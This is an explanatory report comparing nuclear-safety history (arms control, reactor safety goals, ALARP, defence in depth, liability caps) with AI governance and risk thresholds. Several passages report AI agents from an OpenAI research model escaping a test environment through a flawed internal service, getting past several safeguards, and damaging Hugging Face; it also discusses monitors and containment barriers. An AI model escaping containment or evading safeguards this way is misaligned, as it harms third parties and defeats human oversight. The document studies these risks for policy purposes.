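According to Hatz, several of these researchers admit that they are learning from a single case. They also can't know what would have happened if governments had acted differently. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, is an example. One work in the review attributes its failure to Soviet suspicion that it would preserve American dominance, while another also blames secrecy, Cold War tension and American domestic politics. Researchers can't repeat the negotiations without the secrecy to find out how much it mattered.

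Hatz adds that AI develops so quickly that a different part of nuclear history may become the most relevant before researchers have finished studying the current one. She still finds the analogy useful because it gives people concepts for discussing rivalry, provides examples of failed policies to avoid, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires AI to be much like nuclear technology. But the number of studies is little evidence of how reliable their lessons are, because Hatz searched for authors who had found lessons.

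### Three views of the analogy

In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project scientists founded, held a discussion with more than 60 specialists in nuclear policy and AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) calls the analogy between nuclear technology and AI "informative and incomplete". Both could cause a catastrophe, both have civilian and military uses, and governments have tried to control the equipment needed for each.

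Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, makes the strongest argument for the comparison in a background paper. He argues that the Cuban missile crisis and other dangerous moments came less from the bomb than from misperception, poor communication and bad incentives. AI developers also have incentives to release systems quickly and cut corners on testing, so making the systems behave well may not be enough. This argument is about organisations, so it doesn't depend on how the technologies work. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI staff saw warning signs and let the tests continue, which supports his argument.

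*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, is more critical. Its best point is about "surety", the US military's term for the measures that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Armed forces guard the weapons and try to prevent unauthorized use, whereas AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. This is a strong objection to treating a released model like a warhead, but it is weaker for a company's newest models, because developers have sometimes delayed a release or limited it to trusted users.

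Gibbons accepts part of the comparison. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and Gibbons sees a similar danger in letting a few company heads decide which AI models to release. But voters choose the president, Congress can remove the president from office, and officers can refuse an illegal order. Company heads answer to investors, and Gibbons wants regulation to provide the missing checks.

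In *AI and the A-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Klyman and Piliero argue that the differences between nuclear technology and AI matter more than the similarities. Their strongest claim is that no technical line separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. A country can run power reactors without making bomb-grade uranium, but a model that helps chemists design medicines could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

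The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is less clear than some comparisons with AI suggest. Some countries extract plutonium from used fuel for civilian power, and centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb-grade uranium. However, inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. There is no equivalent measurement of whether someone will use an AI model to cause harm, so the line is still clearer for nuclear technology than for AI.

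### Bombs, reactors and the Manhattan Project

People who speak of "the nuclear analogy" may be comparing AI with nuclear weapons, reactors or the Manhattan Project. Each comparison supports different policies.

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons often want rival states to deter one another. One proposal in Hatz's review, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", adapts the Cold War idea that neither side would attack if both expected to be destroyed. A state that tried to dominate the world with superintelligent AI would risk attacks on its data centres. The argument depends on rivals being able to hurt each other, which they probably can, and on their recognising a dangerous project in time.

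Even an atomic explosion can be hard to recognise from a distance. When American aircraft collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet test in 1949, analysts disagreed about whether the traces came from a weapon. Panda writes that President Truman seems to have doubted for years afterwards that the Soviet Union had the bomb. An advance in AI inside a data centre leaves no radioactive traces. If rivals cannot tell how close a project is to success, they may attack too late or attack a harmless project.

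Comparing AI with bombs can also hide what countries would lose by restricting it. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up nuclear weapons but received access to peaceful nuclear technology. Since the most capable AI models are useful for both medicine and weapons, a country that gave them up would lose the civilian benefits too. Panda thinks it will be hard to find a similar bargain for AI.

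The reactor comparison supports safety regulation. Reactor operators and AI developers both want to run something hazardous for its benefits, and a regulator could refuse permission until they show that it is safe enough. Hatz found the studies of domestic safety rules quite optimistic. But developers replace their leading models much faster than utilities replace reactors, and Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it further. The regulator's approval would then apply to a model that people no longer use or have since modified.

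AI's many uses also make it harder to regulate. Horowitz (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, prefers separate rules for each sector. Such rules make sense for a model that both reads medical scans and approves loans, since the harms are so different. They would not cover an agent that escapes from a developer's laboratory before any sector has used it. A single regulator, like the one for reactors, seems better suited to that danger.

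The losses from delay are also much harder to estimate for general-purpose AI models than for reactors. If a regulator holds up a reactor for a year, the country loses a known amount of electricity, which other power stations can usually replace. Holding up a model also means losing uses that nobody has thought of yet. The harm that the delay prevents is just as hard to estimate, so this uncertainty doesn't favour either delay or release.

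People who want to speed up AI and people who fear it both draw on the Manhattan Project. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a similar programme to acquire advanced AI. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) searched Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for the reasons scientists kept working on something they knew was dangerous. Tallarita found that those reasons resemble arguments AI developers make today, and concluded that people will very probably build superintelligent AI if it is possible.

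One shared reason is the fear that a rival will build the technology first. In 1939 Leo Szilard drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be building an atomic bomb. The German programme never came close to producing one. A race can therefore begin even if one side badly overestimates the other, and this could happen as easily with AI.

The analogy fails as an argument that a government can control AI development. The American government owned the Manhattan Project and could have stopped it. Private companies now do most AI research, and several of them compete. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments built two. Participants in the Federation's discussion objected that the US government could not rely on central secrecy or direct control when it was not the main builder of AI.

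### When a lesson transfers

A lesson from nuclear history applies to AI if the feature that made it true in the nuclear case is also present in AI, even if the two technologies are otherwise very different. For example, the lesson about common-cause failures applies to both cooling pumps and language models, because two pumps or two copies of a model can share a defect.

One possible lesson is that governments can limit who builds a dangerous technology by controlling a scarce material. For nuclear weapons, that material is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. For AI, the proposed equivalent is the advanced chips used to train models. Controls on nuclear material work because of five features.

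| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Builders can't do without the material | Yes | Yes, for training a leading model |
| Few suppliers can make it | Yes | Yes |
| Experts know roughly how much is dangerous | Yes, about 8 kilograms of plutonium | No |
| Inspectors can detect it | Often, because it is radioactive | Less easily, though large data centres are hard to hide |
| Every further copy requires more of it | Yes | No, because people can copy a trained model |

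AI has the first two features, so governments could use chip controls to slow down or monitor the training of the largest new models. It lacks the third, which makes it hard to set a limit. If the computing needed to reach some dangerous ability halved every year, a developer would need only an eighth of the original amount after three years, and a limit that was strict at first would no longer prevent developers from reaching that ability. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more harmless users.

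The lack of the fifth feature is more serious. A thief who steals 80 kilograms of plutonium has about ten times the amount that inspectors consider dangerous, but cannot copy it to make more. A stolen AI model can be copied any number of times, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did. The lesson therefore applies to creating new leading models but not to containing those already released or stolen.

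Even the part that applies requires inspectors who can check how people use chips. One study in Hatz's review argues that these checks might be manageable if researchers develop the methods in advance. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) also recommends doing the technical work now, even if a political agreement seems unlikely. Governments would lose little by following this advice, because the research would cost much less than the controls.

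The test depends on knowing why a policy worked in the nuclear case, and historians often disagree about that. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian translation of a September 2026 essay from that American magazine, gives several reasons this didn't happen other than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which many people credit. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland did so because of the cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built weapons despite the treaty.

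The explanations have different implications for AI. If high costs stopped most countries, the lesson is discouraging, because AI models of a given ability keep getting cheaper. If American pressure was decisive, much depends on whether the United States can put similar pressure on countries that want advanced chips.

### A history without its worst outcome

In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) observes that people tend to choose historical comparisons with a reassuring ending. For example, they remember the arms race as a danger that governments managed. In a Financial Times column, Tooze adds that the risk of destroying civilisation began only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. People who compare AI with the Manhattan Project are therefore choosing an episode that ended in victory, before the greatest danger began.

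The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence that the policies of the period worked. Suppose the annual probability of nuclear war would have been 1% without arms control, and arms control halved it. The chance of 77 years without a nuclear war would have been 46% without arms control and 68% with it. That outcome is only about one and a half times as likely if arms control worked, so it can't settle whether governments should copy the policy. If the Cuban missile crisis had ended in nuclear war, historians might have presented deterrence as a mistake to avoid.

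Comparing AI with cyber weapons suggests a different lesson from comparing it with nuclear weapons. Governments can't stop one another from acquiring cyber weapons, because anyone with a copy of the software can use it. The 2017 WannaCry attack, for example, disrupted British hospitals using a tool leaked from the US National Security Agency. Klyman and Piliero conclude that states should limit what they do with such technologies rather than who has them. They cite a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, and propose a similar promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations.

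Cyberweapons resemble AI more closely than nuclear weapons do in that they can be copied, but governments' promises to limit cyberattacks have a mixed record. Within a few years, American officials were accusing China of breaking its 2015 pledge on commercial cyber theft. Such promises also don't stop criminals, or an AI agent that its developer has lost control of. But cyberattacks are common enough for governments to learn from repeated failures, which they could not safely do with nuclear war.

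## Safety limits and decisions under uncertain estimates

Governments had to make safety rules for nuclear weapons and reactors while the estimates of risk were still in doubt, because they could not wait for several catastrophes to show how safe these had to be. Some of these rules set numerical limits, and others require particular safeguards whatever the calculated risk.

### One-point safety

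A nuclear weapon contains ordinary high explosive around a core of plutonium or uranium. When the weapon works as intended, detonators set off the explosive at more than one point at once, which squeezes the core evenly enough to start a nuclear explosion. In a crash or a fire, the explosive might go off at a single point instead. A weapon is "one-point safe" if a detonation at a single point is almost certain to cause no more than a tiny nuclear explosion.

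*Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026) sets the current American limit. If the weapon's explosive detonates at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield equivalent to more than 4 pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The weapon has to meet this limit through its basic design, without an added safety device.

The limit applies once an accident has set off the explosive, so the annual risk also depends on how often that happens. The annual risk of exceeding 4 pounds would be at most 1 in 10 million with one such accident every ten years, and at most 1 in 200,000 with five a year.

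American nuclear agencies used the round figure of one in a million elsewhere too. In 1973, Atomic Energy Commission staff suggested that serious reactor accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Nobody can test a million weapons to check that a design meets the weapons limit, so designers rely on passive features, which keep a weapon safe without power or human action, and argue from physics that these will hold. In practice, the limit sets how strong that argument has to be.

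### The American reactor safety goals

In 1954, Congress required "adequate protection" from nuclear power but did not define the term. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts how the agency tried to quantify it after Three Mile Island. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards drafted trial goals in 1980, and the agency issued the final policy in 1986.

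The NRC's 1986 policy has two numerical objectives, each a share of a risk that people already face. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For the population of the surrounding area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. About 1 in 2,000 Americans dies in an accident each year, so the first objective works out to about 1 in 2 million a year.

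The NRC justified these objectives by saying that reactors should add no significant risk to anyone's life and should be no more dangerous than other ways of generating electricity. Neither aim leads to exactly 0.1%, so the NRC had to judge how small a risk must be before people can reasonably ignore it. Many people in the industry thought 1% was more appropriate.

The version proposed in 1982 also included a guideline that a large core melt should normally be less likely than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The NRC added it because estimates of what happens after a melt were especially uncertain. An industry group had proposed the same figure so that accidents as serious as Three Mile Island would be several decades apart. The advisory committee's reason for the figure was more practical. Analysts would find it very hard to demonstrate a much lower one with confidence, given earthquakes, sabotage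 and multiple failures.

Even this limit is hard to check against experience. If every American plant had been exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one core melt in the country's roughly 5,000 reactor-years would have been about 39%.

The 1986 policy influenced many of the NRC's decisions, though it was not a regulation. The 1983 version left out sabotage because there was no basis for measuring the risk. Misuse would pose the same difficulty for any numerical limit on AI risk.

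### As low as reasonably practicable

Besides meeting safety limits, British nuclear operators must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The test goes back to a 1949 court case, Edwards v National Coal Board, about a miner killed when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, counts money, time and trouble as costs but does not consider whether the operator can afford them.

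In *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, traces the use of three regions of risk to its work on nuclear power stations. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and those in the bottom region are low enough to need little further action. Operators must make those in between as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). For members of the public, the top region starts at about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and the bottom region lies below about 1 in a million.

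HSE first published its reasoning in 1988, after a public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell recommended that it do so. ONR explains that HSE justified its levels by comparing them with other risks that society bears in return for benefits. This comparison is easier to defend for a power station, whose neighbours use electricity, than for a risk that falls mostly on people who gain nothing from it.

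Suppose an accident would do £10 billion of harm, and a safety measure would cut its annual probability from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The measure would prevent an expected £1 million of harm a year. If it costs £2 million a year, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would probably still require it. If it costs £100 million a year, the operator can refuse. At £10 million a year, the operator and the regulator could disagree, because HSE (2025) guidance lets the operator refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and it doesn't define "gross".

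This bias toward safety gives some protection against underestimating the risk. If the true risk is three times the calculated one, the £2 million measure was worth buying after all.

### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means putting several barriers between a hazard and the people it could harm. In a reactor, sealed metal tubes hold the fuel, a sealed steel cooling system surrounds the tubes, and a containment building encloses both. Regulators adopted the principle before anyone could calculate accident probabilities, and kept it afterwards. The NRC considered risk calculations too imprecise to do more than supplement its other methods.

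Three Mile Island shows the value of a barrier that does not depend on predicting the accident. The containment building there would have held in the radioactive material just as well if the core had melted for another reason, as long as the building stayed intact.

The U.S. Department of Energy applies the same principle to work on nuclear weapons. For every credible sequence of events that could cause an accidental nuclear explosion, it requires two independent measures that would each interrupt the sequence. Ideally, one acts early and the other late. Removing the hazard is better than adding a physical safeguard, and a physical safeguard is better than a procedure that people have to remember. A senior official must approve any operation that lacks a second measure.

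Someone still has to decide which accident sequences are credible and whether the safety measures are independent. Fukushima's backup generators seemed to provide many layers of protection, but a single tsunami flooded nearly all of them.

### Fixed requirements in five sectors

Touzet and colleagues found the same combination of fixed requirements and probabilistic assessment in all five sectors they examined.

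| Sector | Fixed requirement | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Emergency cooling must protect the core after a major pipe break, even if the worst single safety failure happens too | Analysts estimate the risk from thousands of accident sequences |
| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Companies rate hazards by likelihood and severity |
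| Finance | Regulators test banks against a severe recession or market crash | Banks estimate the chance of losses above a given size |
| Cybersecurity | Analysts score known flaws by severity, largely ignoring the chance of an attack | Companies simulate their expected yearly losses |
| US Navy submarines | Certification requires verifiable evidence that the hull is watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Engineers estimate risks from new equipment such as lithium-ion batteries |

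The submarine programme is the strictest, and does not accept probabilistic assessments as evidence for certification because nobody can verify them. Cybersecurity fits the pattern least, because a severity score helps staff decide what to repair first but does not guarantee that anything is safe.

Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for AI, and argue that the probability of the most severe outcomes must be zero. No safety rule can ensure that, and the Department of Energy acknowledges in its weapons order that nobody can guarantee absolute prevention.

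Fixed requirements are hard to apply to an AI model because nobody can list every accident that a general-purpose system might cause, the model may find a way around a rule, and developers cannot test a real loss of control. Fixed requirements are more practical for the equipment around the model. For example, a regulator could require two independent barriers between a test environment and the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out through a flaw in a single internal service, so a second barrier might have stopped them.

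### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, private insurers would cover only a small part of the damage that a reactor accident might do, because they had no accident record to base prices on. Companies hesitated to build reactors when one accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability and committed the government to paying for part of the damage.

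*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the cap as the maximum insurance available to the industry. The cap was meant to ensure that victims received some money quickly, but it did not reduce the harm an accident could do. The Atomic Energy Commission's worst case, published the year the cap was set, included $7 billion of property damage. Victims or taxpayers would have had to bear most of such a loss.

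A liability cap can also weaken an operator's incentive to spend on safety. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of damage, the operator's liability stops at $10 billion, and a new safeguard would cut the annual probability of the accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Leaving aside the loss of the plant, the safeguard is worth $5 million a year to society but only $500,000 to the operator, so safety regulation has to compensate for the weaker incentive.

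Kierans and colleagues suggest that a similar cap could encourage AI developers to document their safety practices and seek certification. That could work for moderate-sized accidents. The incentive would be weaker for a catastrophe, since the damage could exceed everything a developer owns, and a company can't lose more than that even without a cap.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

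A capability threshold is based on what an AI model can do. For example, a developer might add safeguards once a model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. A risk threshold is based on how likely and how severe the harm would be. One example is a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the annual probability that misuse of the model kills more than a thousand people.

Two models can have the same capabilities and test scores but pose very different risks. If one developer offers its model to fifty vetted laboratories and another lets anyone download its model, many more people could misuse the second.

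*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers rely on capability thresholds. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 frameworks required stricter safeguards at each successive threshold. Meta's framework used thresholds more as limits that could stop a release or halt development.

Developers have good reason to prefer capability thresholds, because they can measure abilities more easily than the chance of a catastrophe. The NRC's core-melt guideline had a similar advantage over its limits on deaths. But reactor analysts can calculate, at least roughly, how much harm a core melt would do, while nobody has a comparable method for converting a test score into a number of deaths.

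The EU's code of practice requires developers to decide in advance which risks they will accept and to include a safety margin. The margin has to allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, for improvements after testing, and for safeguards that fail. Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards when a model can complete 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. Its testers get the model to complete 40%, but criminals with more time might get it to complete 55%. With a margin of 15 percentage points, the developer would have added the safeguards when its testers reached 35%.

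Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often lacked such margins and mostly judged each risk separately, without saying when the combined risk is too high. Five separate risks that each fall just below a limit could together be nearly five times that limit. In aviation, by contrast, a public regulator sets the maximum acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents instead of leaving it to each manufacturer.

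### Safety cases before and after training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Engineers start a safety case at the beginning of a project and keep revising it until the system goes out of service.

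Feakins and colleagues object that most proposals for AI safety cases focus on the decision to release a finished model. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of choices its engineers made throughout its design, and that a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. An AI safety case begun before training would cover decisions such as which data to leave out and how to keep the model's reasoning readable.

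The incidents of 2026 support their view on timing. An internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face during a test, so a safety case written for a public release would have come too late. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how developers make that decision.

An argument started earlier can still be unsound. Suppose a safety case depends on ten independent claims, each 99% likely to be true. The chance that all ten are true is about 90%. To be 99.99% sure of the whole argument, the developer would need to be about 99.999% sure of each claim. If any claim were false, the safety case would no longer show that the risk was low, though a catastrophe would not necessarily follow.

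People who write a safety case may also look mainly for evidence that the system is safe. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, thinks they should try to show that it is unsafe instead. A developer could give that job to a separate team and publish the strongest objection it finds. This would not reveal every unknown danger, but it would make the safety case harder to treat as a formality.

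### A pause without an agreed probability

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped training and running the research model responsible. OpenAI made that decision without an agreed probability of catastrophe, but it knew that its agents had got through several safeguards and that its staff had taken days to realise it.

That was enough to justify stopping. Similarly, if American reactor operators can't return a required safety system to service within the time their licence allows, they normally have to shut the reactor down, even though an accident that day is very unlikely.

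Deciding when to resume is harder. A reactor operator can repair the pump and test it, and the licence specifies what counts as working. An AI developer can fix the flaw its agents used, but the next model may find another. Before the pause ends, the developer could set conditions for resuming, such as that an outside team has tried and failed to get out of the new test environment, and that staff can stop every agent within ten minutes. Outsiders could check whether the developer had met these conditions, although meeting them would not establish the probability of a catastrophe.

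### Estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10

Suppose a developer plans to train and release a new model, and experts disagree about the chance that it will cause a catastrophe that kills ten million people. Their estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. At $10 million per life, which is close to the value American agencies use, the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion.

A precaution is worth its cost if the probability of the catastrophe is above

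cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × damage)

The costs and effects in the table are invented.

| Decision | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worth it above a probability of | At 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a second network block and an independent monitor | $50 million | 10% | 1 in 200,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Pause for a month to repair known flaws | $2 billion | 30% | 1 in 15,000 | Yes | Yes |
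| Delay the model for two years | $300 billion | 50% | about 1 in 170 | No | Yes |
| Cancel the model | $3 trillion | 100% | about 1 in 33 | No | Yes |

The experts can all recommend the network block, the monitor and the one-month pause even if they still disagree. The case for the pause is less secure because it depends on how much risk the repairs remove. If they removed 10% of the risk instead of 30%, the pause would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 1 in 5,000, and the most optimistic expert would reject it.

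Whether the two-year delay or the cancellation is justified depends on which risk estimates the developer believes. If estimates of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 seem equally credible, their average is about 1 in 36, which justifies the delay but not quite the cancellation. Nine-tenths of that average comes from the highest estimate. Without it, the average falls to about 1 in 270, and the delay no longer seems worthwhile. The developer should therefore spend its time examining the argument for 1 in 10, since refining the lowest estimate would not change either decision.

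A strict limit would produce a different decision. If a regulator refused any model with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing ten million people, it would reject this one on every estimate, without having to settle the dispute. But it would give up the model's benefits even if the most optimistic expert was right.

### Objections to limits and to precaution

Critics say that numerical limits invite false precision. A company that must show a risk below 1 in 10,000 has an incentive to choose assumptions that give 1 in 20,000, and General Electric's odds of one in 400 trillion show how low an estimate such assumptions can produce. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that a single score can hide uncertainty.

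One reply is that officials can use a number without letting it decide the matter. In its 1982 proposal, the NRC told its staff to treat risk assessments as one factor among several, and to record the assumptions and uncertainties in them. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute thought people should accept a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 a year for each person, but he proposed designing reactors for 1 in 100 million. An estimate could then be too low by a factor of 10,000 without the real risk exceeding his limit. Such a margin is useful only if designers can make a credible case that they have met the lower figure, and AI developers cannot yet make that case for the risk of a catastrophe. A limit on something they can measure, such as how often two monitors miss the same dangerous action, would be harder to manipulate than a limit on that risk.

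The other objection is that precaution can cause harm, including deaths. The NRC's advisory committee cited an estimate that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, about what a large modern reactor generates in 15 months. If a country delayed a reactor and burned coal instead, the delay would probably kill people. Delaying an AI model could likewise postpone a medical treatment.

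Supporters of precaution can reply that a delay usually postpones a technology's benefits, while a catastrophe may be permanent, but patients who die during the delay never receive those benefits. ALARP handles this problem better than an absolute ban because it considers a precaution's drawbacks, yet still requires more safety than it would if it gave drawbacks and benefits equal weight. To judge a two-year delay, a regulator would need to estimate both the lives lost by waiting and the lives put at risk by going ahead, and both estimates would be uncertain.
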